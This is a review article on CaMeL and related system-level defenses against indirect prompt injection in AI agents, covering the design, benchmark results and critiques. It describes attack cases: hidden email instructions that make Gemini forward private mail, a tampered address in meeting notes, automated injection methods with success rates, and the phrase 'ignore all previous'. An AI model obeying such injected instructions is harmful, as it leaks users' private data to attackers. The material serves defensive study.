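# Reception and Criticism of CaMeL and Chongyang Shi's System-Level Agent Defenses

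## What CaMeL does and Chongyang Shi's part in it

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) is a software design for protecting AI agents, programs in which a large language model carries out tasks by calling tools such as an email client, a calendar or a file store. Ten researchers from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, including Chongyang Shi of Google DeepMind, published it in March 2025 in the paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. CaMeL counters an attack called indirect prompt injection through the software around the model, without training the model to resist. Security researchers call this a system-level defense.

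### Indirect prompt injection

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent has fetched as one stream of text. Nothing in the stream reliably separates instructions from material the model should only read, so an attacker who can write into an email, a web page or a shared document can try to give the agent instructions. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, give the example of a user who regularly asks Gemini, Google's AI model, to summarize unread emails. The attacker sends that user an email with a hidden instruction, and Gemini forwards the user's private mail to the attacker. The user has done nothing wrong in this indirect attack, unlike in a direct prompt injection, where the user types the malicious text.

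Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich and a co-author of CaMeL, finds it especially worrying that the attack sits in "completely static data". In *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled*, a profile by Schmidt Sciences, one of the project's funders, Tramèr says models have become better at telling instructions from data but are "still very, very far from being reliable".

### The dual-model design and its flaw

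In April 2023 the software developer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", proposed splitting an agent's work between two models. The privileged model takes the user's request, plans the task and can call tools, but it never sees untrusted data. The quarantined model reads the untrusted data and has no tools. Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that the two communicate through placeholders. For example, the quarantined model summarizes an email, the software stores the summary under a label, and the privileged model can use the label to tell the software to display the summary without seeing it.

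This stops the crude version of the attack, since an email that demands the whole inbox now reaches only a model that cannot send anything. "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design", the paper that introduced CaMeL, describes a remaining gap. In its example, a user asks the agent to send Bob a document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document, and send it. But the quarantined model has to read the notes to extract those details. If an attacker has put text into the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The agent then follows the plan correctly but sends the document to the attacker.

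The example depends on the difference between control flow (which actions the agent takes, in what order and under what conditions) and data flow (which values pass from one action to the next). Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) use this distinction in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* to describe the limit of the two-model split. The split fixes the control flow, because the planner never sees anything an attacker has touched. It does not fix the arguments of each tool call or the values that determine which branch of the plan the agent follows.

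### How CaMeL handles the request about Bob

CaMeL keeps Willison's two models and adds a layer that follows the data. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted version of Python, a language that the authors chose because current models write it well. For Bob's document, a simplified plan might look like this:

```
notes    = find_recent_meeting_notes()
address  = query_quarantined_llm("Find Bob's email address in [notes]",
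                                 output_schema=EmailStr)
name     = query_quarantined_llm("Find the document Bob asked for in [notes]",
                                 output_schema=str)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

The privileged model writes all five statements before the system reads the notes. The second and third statements call the quarantined model like an ordinary function, and the schema restricts what type of answer it can return. If the plan expects an email address, the schema rules out a paragraph of instructions but still allows a wrong address that is well formed. CaMeL's other mechanisms exist to handle that case.

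A custom interpreter runs the program. It breaks the code into a tree of small operations and carries out each one itself, so it can record which earlier values went into every new one. It also attaches tags, called capabilities, to each value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), an extension of the system, describes two kinds of tag, one recording the value's sources and the other recording who may read it. In Bob's case, the address and the document's name both come from the meeting notes, so they inherit the notes' untrusted status. They keep that status even though the quarantined model has processed the text, because tags carry over to any value derived from a tagged one.

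Before a tool runs, the interpreter checks a security policy, which is a Python function that receives the requested tool call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call and gives a reason. In the simple rule set that Willison sketches, the agent may always read email but may send it only to a trusted recipient. If the extracted address is already trusted under the user's policies, the message is sent without interruption. If it is unknown, the system can show the user the message and ask for approval. A stricter policy can also use the document's tags, so that the call fails if the document is private and the recipient is not among its permitted readers. The attacker's address would normally lead to a request for approval or a failed call.

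Policies can set conditions on a type of action instead of banning it outright. Aktagon's *CaMeL* (2026), a third-party summary, describes a policy that allows a calendar invitation if every participant may already read the event's title, description and location, or if the user supplied all the participants directly. An invitation with a participant added by an attacker fails both conditions, while ordinary invitations still go through.

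The plan and the policies give two separate protections. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the first as control-flow integrity, which means that an agent's execution stays within a plan determined only by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data may still influence which branch of the plan runs, but it cannot add a branch or a tool call. CaMeL provides this protection even without policies. Only the policies protect the values inside the calls, and how well they do so depends on how good their rules are.

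The split can also protect privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a plan, so a smaller model can do the quarantined work, possibly on the user's own computer. The company that hosts the privileged model would then see the request but none of the emails or files.

### Results on AgentDojo

Edoardo Debenedetti, the first author of the CaMeL paper, and his colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. According to Invariant Labs' release announcement, *AgentDojo* (2024), the benchmark measures agents' usefulness and resistance to attack together. Both matter, since an agent that refused every request would be secure but useless. Peters-Gill and colleagues count 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals across the benchmark's four suites. Utility is the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly, and the attack success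 rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and Tramèr also helped to create the benchmark.

Published figures for CaMeL's utility differ because they come from different versions of the paper. The original version reported 67 percent of AgentDojo tasks, the figure cited in Tallam and Miller's *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a set of proposals for making the system fit for businesses. The abstract of the revised version gives 77 percent, against 84 percent for an agent with no defense, and Aktagon repeats those numbers. By the revised paper's own measurements, the defense lowers utility by seven percentage points. Later reruns on the banking tasks found a much larger drop with the policies switched on.

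Aktagon reports that successful attacks fell to zero across most models and suites. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) trace the successful injections in CaMeL's own evaluation to two cases. In the first, the user tells the agent to read a file and make whatever payment the file specifies, but an attacker has replaced the file's contents. The agent does what the user asked, and CaMeL's threat model excludes this attack. The second case is closer to a fault in the benchmark than to a breach. The agent quotes hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo counts the quotation as a successful attack because its scoring looks for a matching string.

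The Schmidt Sciences profile says in one place that CaMeL resists "nearly all known exploits" and in another that it fended off all known prompt injection attacks. The first wording fits the results better, but even that is more than a single benchmark can establish.

### What the authors conceded

The paper has a section titled "So, are prompt injections solved now?", and the answer begins with "No". The authors see the policies as the main difficulty. Someone has to write a rule for each tool, decide which recipients and sources to trust, and revise the rules as tools and colleagues change. The authors say this work falls on users.

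They also acknowledge user fatigue. People who must approve one action after another stop reading the requests and click yes, which can let an attack through. A rule that trusts fewer recipients leaves fewer addresses through which data can escape, but it sends the user more requests. Willison otherwise welcomed the design but worried about this dependence on users' judgment.

CaMeL's guarantee has two further limits. It assumes that the user's request, the system's instructions and the output of some tools are trustworthy, so it does not protect a user who pastes in a malicious prompt. Its developers also had not formally proved that the interpreter enforces what it should, and Garby and colleagues quote them as calling formalization a "crucial direction" for further work. The phrase "provable security", which accompanies the 77 percent figure, therefore should not be taken to mean that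 there is a mathematical proof of the whole system.

### Shi's role and the Gemini report

Shi is the eighth of ten authors on the CaMeL paper, which later appeared at the 2026 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning. CaMeL is not Shi's own system, and the order of names does not show who designed which part. Shi's part in the Gemini report of May 2025 is much clearer, as Shi is its first author and co-led the project with Jamie Hayes. According to the report's statement of contributions, Shi designed the architectures for the attacks, the defenses and their integration with Gemini's training, while other team members did most of the implementation. Hayes, Ilia Shumailov and Andreas Terzis also worked on both papers.

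The Gemini report examines how far training alone can make a model resist injected instructions. The team built simulated conversations that contained a private detail, such as a passport number. The user then asked Gemini to summarize an email or a calendar invitation in which the attacker had planted instructions. An attack counted as successful only if Gemini made a working tool call that sent the correct private detail to the attacker.

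Automated methods wrote the malicious text. In the Actor-Critic method, one model proposes an injection and another suggests improvements, guided by how likely the target is to comply. Beam Search adds random text fragments and keeps those that make the target more likely to comply. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) develops several injections in parallel and discards the weak ones, and it needs only the target's replies. Against Gemini 2.0 without defenses, at least one of these methods succeeded on more than 70 percent of test conversations in every setting, and it cost the attacker less than ten dollars.

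The team then tested eight published or in-house defenses, including prompt warnings, paraphrasing of the retrieved text and separate models that look for attacks. They first used injections written against the undefended model, then adaptive attacks, which the attacker develops with the defense in place. A defense that works against a fixed list of attacks can fail against one designed to beat it. In 16 of 24 pairings of attack and defense, the adaptive version did as well as or better than the earlier version.

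Gemini 2.5 showed the same effect after Google trained it on thousands of successful injections. Injections written for Gemini 2.0 worked 92 percent of the time on that model but only 18 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5. The results of new attacks designed for Gemini 2.5 were less reassuring. The figures below are attack success rates for stealing a passport number.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
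| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Training lowered attack success rates by about 47 percentage points on average, and Shi and colleagues found no noticeable loss in the model's general abilities. The training stopped nearly all attacks made of random fragments. Attacks in natural language succeeded much more often, especially in the calendar setting, whose tool the team had deliberately left out of the training data. These results are for models from early 2025, so they don't show how resistant Gemini is now.

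Those numbers support using several layers of defense. Nobody can list every possible attack in advance, and it is unknown how well training a model on known attacks protects it against others. Greater capability alone does not solve this, because a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better. Layering did help in the one combination the team reports. On the calendar task, TAP's success rate was 10.8 percent against Gemini 2.0 with a warning in the prompt, and 6.2 percent against the trained Gemini 2.5 with the same warning. However, the warning simply told the model not to reveal private information, which a real user will sometimes want to share.

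Even 6.2 percent is a lot for an attacker who can send thousands of emails. Shi and colleagues conclude that training is necessary but should not be a deployed model's only protection, and they name CaMeL as a system-level defense that could complement it. Evidence from outside Google supports this conclusion. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a study of a large public competition, attacks that beat the most robust models also worked on all the other models, at rates between 44 and 81 percent. The organizers also call for designs that keep untrusted inputs away from an agent's control flow.

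## What practitioners said and what they built

Simon Willison reviewed CaMeL on 11 April 2025, a few weeks after the paper came out, and called it the first credible mitigation for prompt injection he had seen. He had been writing about the attack for two and a half years, with "alarmingly little progress" against it in that time. He liked that CaMeL relies on capabilities and data-flow tracking, which he described as tried and proven ideas from security engineering, instead of adding a second AI to catch what the first one misses.

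### Why a 99 percent detector fails

Many defenses against prompt injection are detectors, models trained on past injections to recognize new ones. Willison regards a detector that catches 99 percent of attacks as useless, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. If each malicious email had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 100 would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and one who sent 300 would have a 95 percent chance. An attacker who learned from each failure could do better.

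Willison compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed by a user becomes part of a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by marking the user's text as data, so they don't have to detect suspicious strings. CaMeL tries to create a similar separation between commands and data in the software around the model.

His standard had become stricter by April 2026, when he appeared on the Lenny's Newsletter podcast episode *An AI state of the union*. He said that a filter that stops 97 percent of attacks still lets three in a hundred steal all of the user's information. He wanted proof that the attacks no longer work, and even a perfect test score would not be enough, though he could not imagine what such a proof would look like. CaMeL did not meet that standard when he first praised it, because its interpreter was unverified. His argument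 is weaker against a detector used as one of several layers, which only has to reduce the number of attacks that reach the next defense.

Willison had proposed the earlier two-model design, and he admitted that this partly explained his enthusiasm. But he also explained at length to his readers a flaw in that design that he had learned about from the paper.

Later the same month, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) wrote in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* that CaMeL "seems like an important advance". Beyond that remark, the post is mostly a quotation from a news article, with a link to Willison's analysis, and adds no separate assessment. One reader, Clive Robinson, commented that building secure systems from untrusted parts has been standard practice for a couple of thousand years.

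In June 2025 a group that included Edoardo Debenedetti and Florian Tramèr, two of CaMeL's authors, published a catalog of six designs for agents that resist prompt injection. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, identifies CaMeL as the source of one of them, the "code-then-execute" pattern. All six limit what an agent can do, on the principle that untrusted text a model has read must not be able to trigger a consequential action. Willison thought this trade-off would be unpopular, but he trusted the catalog more because its authors acknowledged the trade-off.

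### Approval fatigue

Willison's main objection to CaMeL was that ordinary users would have to manage security policies. This made him "deeply nervous" because he had worked in application security for two decades and still had not fully figured out the permission system of Amazon's cloud service. He was just as worried about requests for approval. The security researcher Troy Hunt had fallen for a phishing email a month earlier while jet-lagged, and Willison took this as evidence that even the most cautious people approve things they shouldn't. He hoped for a version of CaMeL with well-chosen defaults and a clear interface.

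A year later he told Lenny's Newsletter that CaMeL offered a solution, because a system that tracks which values are tainted can ask the user only about risky actions.

Anthropic has since measured how often people approve dangerous commands when they face frequent permission requests. Willison describes the experiment, which Anthropic published in August 2026, in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, his archive of shorter posts. The 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it was promoting "auto mode", in which a model decides on permissions for the user and which would have blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers were also working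 through a stream of coding requests, and someone who sees one request a week might read it more carefully. Still, when a CaMeL policy leaves the final decision to the user, that defense could be far weaker than the detectors Willison rejects.

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos raises the same objection. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta* advises companies to approve safe, frequent actions automatically and to keep human approval for rare and irreversible ones. It also recommends tying each approval cryptographically to one specific request, for example through a fingerprint check on the user's device. That would stop a hijacked agent from faking or reusing an approval, though a tired person could still approve a harmful request.

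### Tallam and Miller's proposals for businesses

Krti Tallam and Emma Miller of SentinelAI, a San Francisco company, proposed a set of changes in July 2025 that would make CaMeL cheaper to run, ask for fewer approvals and cover more attacks. Tallam and Miller deal with approvals by sorting actions into three tiers:

- **Green:** the agent may read public or openly shared internal data, such as a list of calendar events, after a basic check of where the values came from.
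- **Yellow:** changes within the user's own environment, such as moving a file to a shared folder, need a quick confirmation if any argument is untrusted.
- **Red:** actions that are irreversible or visible outside, such as sending an email or wiring money, go through CaMeL's full checks and also need multi-factor approval.

The tiers might not reduce interruptions. Under the simple rule Willison sketched, an assistant can email a trusted recipient without asking the user, whereas the red tier would require multi-factor approval. An assistant that mostly sends email could therefore interrupt its user more often under the tiers. The yellow example, moving a private file to a shared folder, is also riskier than it looks because it changes who can read the file.

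Two other proposals extend CaMeL to attacks it does not cover. One is a gateway that screens the user's own prompt before planning starts, in case someone has tricked the user into pasting in malicious text. It would check the reputation of links, look for statistically odd text and flag phrases such as "ignore all previous". The other is an audit of everything the agent writes, because a faithful summary of a PDF could repeat an instruction to forward the file to an outside address, and an employee might obey it.

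Both proposals bring back the fallible detection that Willison was glad CaMeL avoided. Tallam and Miller call keyword filters brittle and say they block fewer than 30 percent of new jailbreak strategies, yet their gateway includes one. For the output audit, they cite language models that score above 90 percent on MNLI, a benchmark in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, with no attacker trying to fool it. These checks can only block things, so adding them would not weaken CaMeL's existing guarantee, but a company could not treat the new attacks as solved.

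A company with hundreds of tools, each with its own policy function, would soon have duplicate and inconsistent rules. Tallam and Miller suggest keeping the rules in one place and writing them in a language designed for access rules, such as Rego. An administrator could then write "share only within our domain" once and apply it to every tool. They also suggest tagging values that come from a user's uploaded files, so that a policy can keep those values out of irreversible actions unless someone grants an exception. Central rules are easier to test and audit, but someone still has to decide what the rules should be.

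CaMeL also calls models more often than an ordinary agent does. Tallam and Miller estimate that having the quarantined model go through ten emails could take more than ten seconds. They suggest three remedies:

- **Cached plans:** the system stores plans for common requests and reuses them. It would find a stored plan by a hash of the prompt, a short code computed from the text, so a user who phrased the request differently would normally miss the cache.
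- **Ordinary parsers:** conventional code extracts values from structured data without calling a model.
- **Batching:** the quarantined model reads many items in one prompt, for example to extract the amounts from 100 receipts. This has a security cost that they do not discuss, because a malicious instruction in one receipt could then change the amounts read from the other 99.

Their last proposed changes address side channels, through which a program reveals a secret by how often it repeats a step, how long it runs or whether it fails. They would cap loops that depend on secret data, return errors as ordinary values so that the program continues in the same way, and pad sensitive operations to their longest possible duration. These are established techniques, but padding would slow down a system they already consider slow. They also propose a strict mode for loops that depend on a secret.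 It would either block any action that changes something or ask the user to confirm it, so users would have more actions to approve.

Tallam and Miller offer little evidence for their combined system. They report that screening a prompt takes less than five milliseconds and that caching combined with parsers saves up to 50 percent of tokens and time, but both figures come from "internal tests" that they do not describe. They support their claim that tiers preserve more than 90 percent of legitimate work with a US government guide to defining access control. Their citation for CaMeL points to a different paper, about poisoning a model's training data. They did not build the combined system or run it on AgentDojo, so their work is best read as a list of engineering ideas.

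### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Google has put part of CaMeL's approach into Chrome. The browser's agent uses Gemini to carry out tasks on websites, such as collecting ingredients from one site and adding them to a shopping cart on another. In December 2025 the Chrome security team introduced a component called the User Alignment Critic. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) names Willison's two-model pattern and CaMeL as partial inspirations for it.

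The agent works one step at a time. A planning model reads the current page and proposes an action, such as clicking a button. The critic, a separate model built with Gemini, receives a description of the proposed action without the raw page content and judges whether the action serves the user's goal. If it doesn't, the critic vetoes it and sends the planner the reason, so the planner can propose a different action. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

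Chrome keeps CaMeL's idea that a model shielded from untrusted content should control what the agent does. But CaMeL's shielded model plans the actions in advance, whereas Chrome's can only reject actions chosen by a planner exposed to that content. Parker accepts that this planner is "inherently vulnerable" to injection. Chrome therefore loses control-flow integrity and relies on another model's judgment to block malicious actions, which is the kind of protection Willison distrusts.

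The critic should be able to spot fairly easily an attack that takes the agent far from its task, such as opening a bank's website when the user wants a T-shirt. A fake review that steers the planner toward a dishonest seller would be harder to catch, because the user did ask for a T-shirt to be added to the cart. CaMeL's tags could show that the choice of seller came from an untrusted review, but Parker describes no equivalent for individual values in Chrome. Parker also says only that the web cannot poison the critic "directly". An indirect route may remain, because the planner has read the page and chooses the action that the critic sees.

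This looser design suits a browser better in one respect. An agent often has no information about a page's buttons until it opens the page, so it is hard to write a complete plan in advance.

Chrome makes up for some of the loss by limiting where data can go. For each task, a gating function that is never exposed to untrusted web content approves the relevant origins (roughly, websites). The full design separates these into two "origin sets", one of sites the agent may only read and one of sites where it may also click and type. This is a coarse form of data-flow control, because a hijacked agent cannot send data to a site outside the second set. It does little against an attacker who can post on an approved site. The first release tracked only the sites where the agent may act.

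As the next safeguard, the agent asks the user before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as banking or medical ones, and before it signs in with a saved password. It also tries to pause before purchases, payments and messages. A separate classifier checks every page for injections. Google tests these layers with automated attacks and pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for breaches, but Parker gives no attack success rates, so outsiders can't tell how much the critic contributes.

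In August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) still listed the critic as one of three pillars of security for Chrome's "auto browse" feature, along with the limits on sites and human approval. Berschadski writes more confidently than Parker, saying that the critic vetoes a hijacked action "instantly" and that Chrome requires approval before any high-stakes action. The post is addressed to business customers and includes no test results to support the stronger wording.

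### The search for a full implementation

At least one company says it built its product more directly on the design. Sequrity AI's *Single-LLM vs. Dual-LLM Agents* cites the CaMeL paper and describes the same components, and the company says it "started from" this architecture to build secure agents. It gives no test results there. It also claims that a tricked quarantined model can only return malformed data, but the example of Bob's address shows that this overstates the protection.

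In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES, a system that closely resembles CaMeL, as an experimental addition to its Agent Framework for developers. FIDES comes from a different paper, and Microsoft's announcement, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), does not mention CaMeL. FIDES's labels, which record trustworthiness and confidentiality, work much like CaMeL's capabilities. In Microsoft's example, an attacker hides instructions in a software bug report that tell the agent to read a file of passwords and post the contents publicly. The agent may read the file, but the software then blocks the public comment because private data has entered the conversation.

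By default, FIDES also sends untrusted text to a quarantined model. If a developer turns this off, FIDES marks the rest of the session as untrusted after reading one untrusted bug report, whereas CaMeL tracks each value separately. FIDES depends on careful labeling because it treats data from an unlabeled tool as trusted and public.

None of this had persuaded practitioners looking for a working CaMeL. In January, Willison (2026) wrote in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* that CaMeL was still the most promising direction he knew of, but that after ten months he had not seen a convincing implementation. He was writing about OpenClaw, a personal assistant that many people had connected to their private email despite the risk. He said much the same in April. McKerchar also considers CaMeL a particularly strong defense but finds no production-grade version, and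 lists Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI among the tools that have not adopted it.

One possible reason is that ordinary defenses have improved. In June 2026 Willison reported on a public challenge to extract a secret from an OpenClaw assistant by email. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, all of which failed. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, a standard statistical rule makes that result compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4 percent, and only for attacks like the ones tested. Willison asked for more independent confirmation. Later in August the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on auto mode that worked 80 percent of the time. It tricked Claude Code into unpacking an archive and running code that loaded a malicious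 file from it, without the model following an instruction hidden in a web page.

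## What tests show about policies and lost utility

The revised CaMeL paper reports that the defense lowers utility by seven percentage points across AgentDojo. Garby and colleagues found a much larger loss when they reran CaMeL on the benchmark's banking tasks with its security policies off and then on. Turning them on cut the number of completed tasks almost in half.

### The banking rerun

The banking suite has 16 user tasks, and the team ran each one three times on two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5. They also ran every task with each of nine attacks three times, for a planned 432 attack runs per model. The table includes Randori, an agent the team built in its own programming language.

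| System | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks blocked, of runs that finished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 231 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 357 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 430 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 432 of 432 |

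With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the 588 runs that finished, out of 864 planned. Some attacks might have succeeded in the runs that did not finish.

The utility figures are also uncertain, because 16 tasks are a small sample of banking tasks. The 95 percent confidence interval for CaMeL is about 11 to 64 percent with policies, and 43 to 90 percent without them on GPT-5.2. These intervals overlap, but they mainly reflect uncertainty about how well each result might carry over to other banking tasks. On these 16 tasks, the drop is hard to attribute to chance, since CaMeL completed 14 fewer runs with policies on one model and 16 fewer on the other.

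Randori did nearly twice as well as CaMeL with policies, though Randori's team has an obvious interest in that comparison. Randori also follows looser rules, since it implements only some of CaMeL's policies and its plans may "endorse" an untrusted value, which means marking it as trusted. For example, if the user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file, the plan can endorse the file's contents so that the payment goes through. When the team removed this option, Randori's score on MiMo-v2.5 fell from 31 runs to 26. Endorsement also allowed the two successful attacks, in which the attacker replaced a file's contents with a false payment request.

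Even with policies off, only 5 of the 622 attack runs that finished succeeded, so there were few attacks left for policies to stop. In 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack, the attacker needs an action that a normal plan for the user's task would not contain. Control-flow integrity usually stops such attacks without a policy. For example, an injection that demands a money transfer fails while the agent is summarizing recent transactions, because the plan includes no transfer.

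Two of the five successes came from this supposedly easy group. The user had told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool. The attacker, who controlled the file, could then choose any of them. Control-flow integrity formally held, because the attacker added nothing to the plan, but it no longer provided any protection.

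On AgentDojo, the policies stopped the last 1 percent of attacks but also almost half of the useful work. This result probably understates their value, because the benchmark's attacks use fixed wording and usually aim at an action far from the user's task. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, a position paper written mostly at NVIDIA, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) note that a real attacker could change a detail of an action the user wants, such as sending $1,000 instead of $100. Control-flow integrity doesn't prevent that, so the policies would matter more against such attacks.

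Results from other groups suggest that the banking figures are not due to chance. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova tested a rival system on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL completed 7 of the 21 tasks, while the rival completed 15 without its policies and 8 with them. The rival's developers argue that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". On that view, some loss of utility is appropriate, because an agent can fail a task by sensibly refusing to do whatever a file tells it.

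Nikolaou and colleagues, who built the extension CaMeLoT, ran CaMeL with policies on all 97 AgentDojo tasks, without attacks. By their counts, it completed 6 of 16 banking tasks, 6 of 21 Slack tasks, 9 of 20 travel tasks and 28 of 40 office tasks. That is about half of the tasks, far below the 77 percent in the CaMeL paper, but the policies account for only part of the gap. The team used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 22 cases the plan didn't do what the user had asked. Such plans caused nearly every failure in the travel suite. Most of the failures caused by policies were in banking and Slack.

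### A payment rule that errs in both directions

Xiang and colleagues show how a reasonable-looking policy can reduce utility. CaMeL's rule for sending money allows a transfer only if the user alone specified the recipient and the recipient may see all the payment details. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a bill sent from a certain email address. The account to pay comes from the email or the attached invoice, so the rule blocks a legitimate payment.

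Xiang and colleagues think the rule can work in the narrow setting of a benchmark. The banking rerun suggests that it works poorly even there, because three of the 16 tasks require the agent to read a file and act on its contents. But those tasks make up only nine of the 48 runs, so they can't account for the whole drop. Some of the rest may come from rules about who is allowed to read a value, which Nikolaou and colleagues name as a common reason CaMeL blocks plans that their own checker accepts.

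The same payment rule is too lenient about the amount. In another of Xiang and colleagues' examples, the user asks the agent to pay Joe back for flowers he bought at a certain store. The rule accepts Joe as the recipient because the user named him. But the agent has to look up the price on the web, where an attacker can plant a higher one. The rule doesn't restrict where the amount comes from, so it allows the inflated payment.

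A policy could require the amount to come from a trusted source as well. That would stop the attack, but it would also block the legitimate repayment, because the true price comes from the web too. CaMeL's tags can't show whether a value is correct. A spending limit would cap the damage. Asking the user to confirm the amount would resolve the uncertainty, but it risks approval fatigue.

Xiang and colleagues attribute the problem to applying one fixed rule per tool to every task. Writing new rules for each request would help with some tasks but not all. If a developer asks an agent to find out why a service keeps crashing, for example, nobody knows at the start which error log holds the evidence or which code the agent will need to change after reading it. Rules strict enough to be useful would probably block something the agent needs.

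### AgentDyn and plans that have to change

The plan itself can run into the same problem. Xiang and colleagues describe an agent that must fetch last week's sales from a billing service and plot them. The service returns an error because its operator has moved the data to a new address. An ordinary agent would look up the new address and try again, but one that must stick to its original plan could repeat the failing call forever.

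Their description of CaMeL as having no feedback is overstated. Garby and colleagues explain that CaMeL lets the privileged model rewrite its program after an error, and censors error messages to limit what untrusted data can reach the model. This is enough to fix a coding mistake, but it may not help when the correction itself, such as a new address, is in text that the privileged model must not see.

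AgentDojo hardly tests this weakness, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require it. The tasks cover shopping, work on GitHub, and daily life. They take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's, and each contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party. For example, a bank may refuse a payment above $500 until the agent enters a one-time password sent by email. The user's request gives no hint that this email will come, and the agent has to follow it while ignoring malicious messages.

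CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks on any of the 12 models that Li and colleagues tested. No attack succeeded either, but that is weak evidence of security because the agent completed no tasks. Without a defense, GPT-4o completed 53 percent of the tasks, and the benchmark's standard attack succeeded against it 38 percent of the time.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Under Fire*, later reproduced both zeros on GPT-4o-mini, one of those 12 models, and got the same results on a new model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. When they gave CaMeL the attackers' 28 goals as ordinary user requests, it completed 13, so the zeros don't come from a total breakdown of the software. But the undefended agents completed 27 or 28 of these requests, which Li and colleagues had deliberately kept simple. Fixed plans therefore can't be the only reason CaMeL did so badly, unless many of these requests also trigger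 unexpected steps.

Poor preparation could also explain the zeros. CaMeL needs a policy for each tool, and its planner needs a description of a tool's output to write code that uses it. AgentDyn introduced new tools and more realistic formats such as HTML web pages. Li and colleagues say only that they used each defense's official code, and Wang and colleagues changed nothing in CaMeL's code except a model's name. Neither team mentions writing policies or output descriptions for the new tasks, so it is unclear whether CaMeL had suitable ones. The zeros therefore don't show how a carefully configured version would do. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, although CaMeL normally asks when an action is doubtful.

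AgentDyn shares some authors with DRIFT, a competing defense that it tests. DRIFT makes a plan in advance but can revise it. It completed 30 percent of the tasks on GPT-4o but less than 2 percent on GPT-5.1, so the benchmark does not make it look good. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had the best balance of utility and security. It completed 55 percent of the tasks, but 9 percent of attacks succeeded, a rate Willison would consider far too high.

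Six percent of AgentDojo's tasks need a new plan, compared with all of AgentDyn's. Neither figure measures how often agents need one in real work. An assistant that files expenses might rarely need a new plan, while a coding agent that runs tests and fixes whatever fails would need one constantly.

### Letting a restricted model approve changes

Xiang and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose agent must be able to change both its plan and its policies as it works. They argue against relying on a plan with a branch for every likely problem, because nobody can list every error in advance and an attacker who controls what the agent reads may be able to steer it into the wrong branch. One of them, Chaowei Xiao, also co-wrote AgentDyn, so the two papers are not independent.

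Their proposal lets outside information reach the planner, which CaMeL was built to prevent. The system then has to distinguish harmless changes of plan from malicious ones. They would use ordinary code wherever a clear rule exists, such as a ban on writing files outside a certain folder. But it's hard to write code that checks whether a new web address is relevant to the user's task, so they would use a language model to judge such questions.

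A judge that reads a malicious web page can itself be manipulated by the injection, so the system would show it only a structured record of the agent's actions and the exact change the agent proposes. In the billing example, the judge would see that the agent proposes to replace one address with another and adjust how it reads the reply. The judge would not see the page that suggested the change, and it could only approve or reject the change. Chrome's User Alignment Critic is based on much the same idea.

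They also suggest having a model write a small checking program before the agent uses a page's contents. If the user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the program could accept only a number from the correct table cell. This blocks instructions hidden in the surrounding text, but not a false number in the cell.

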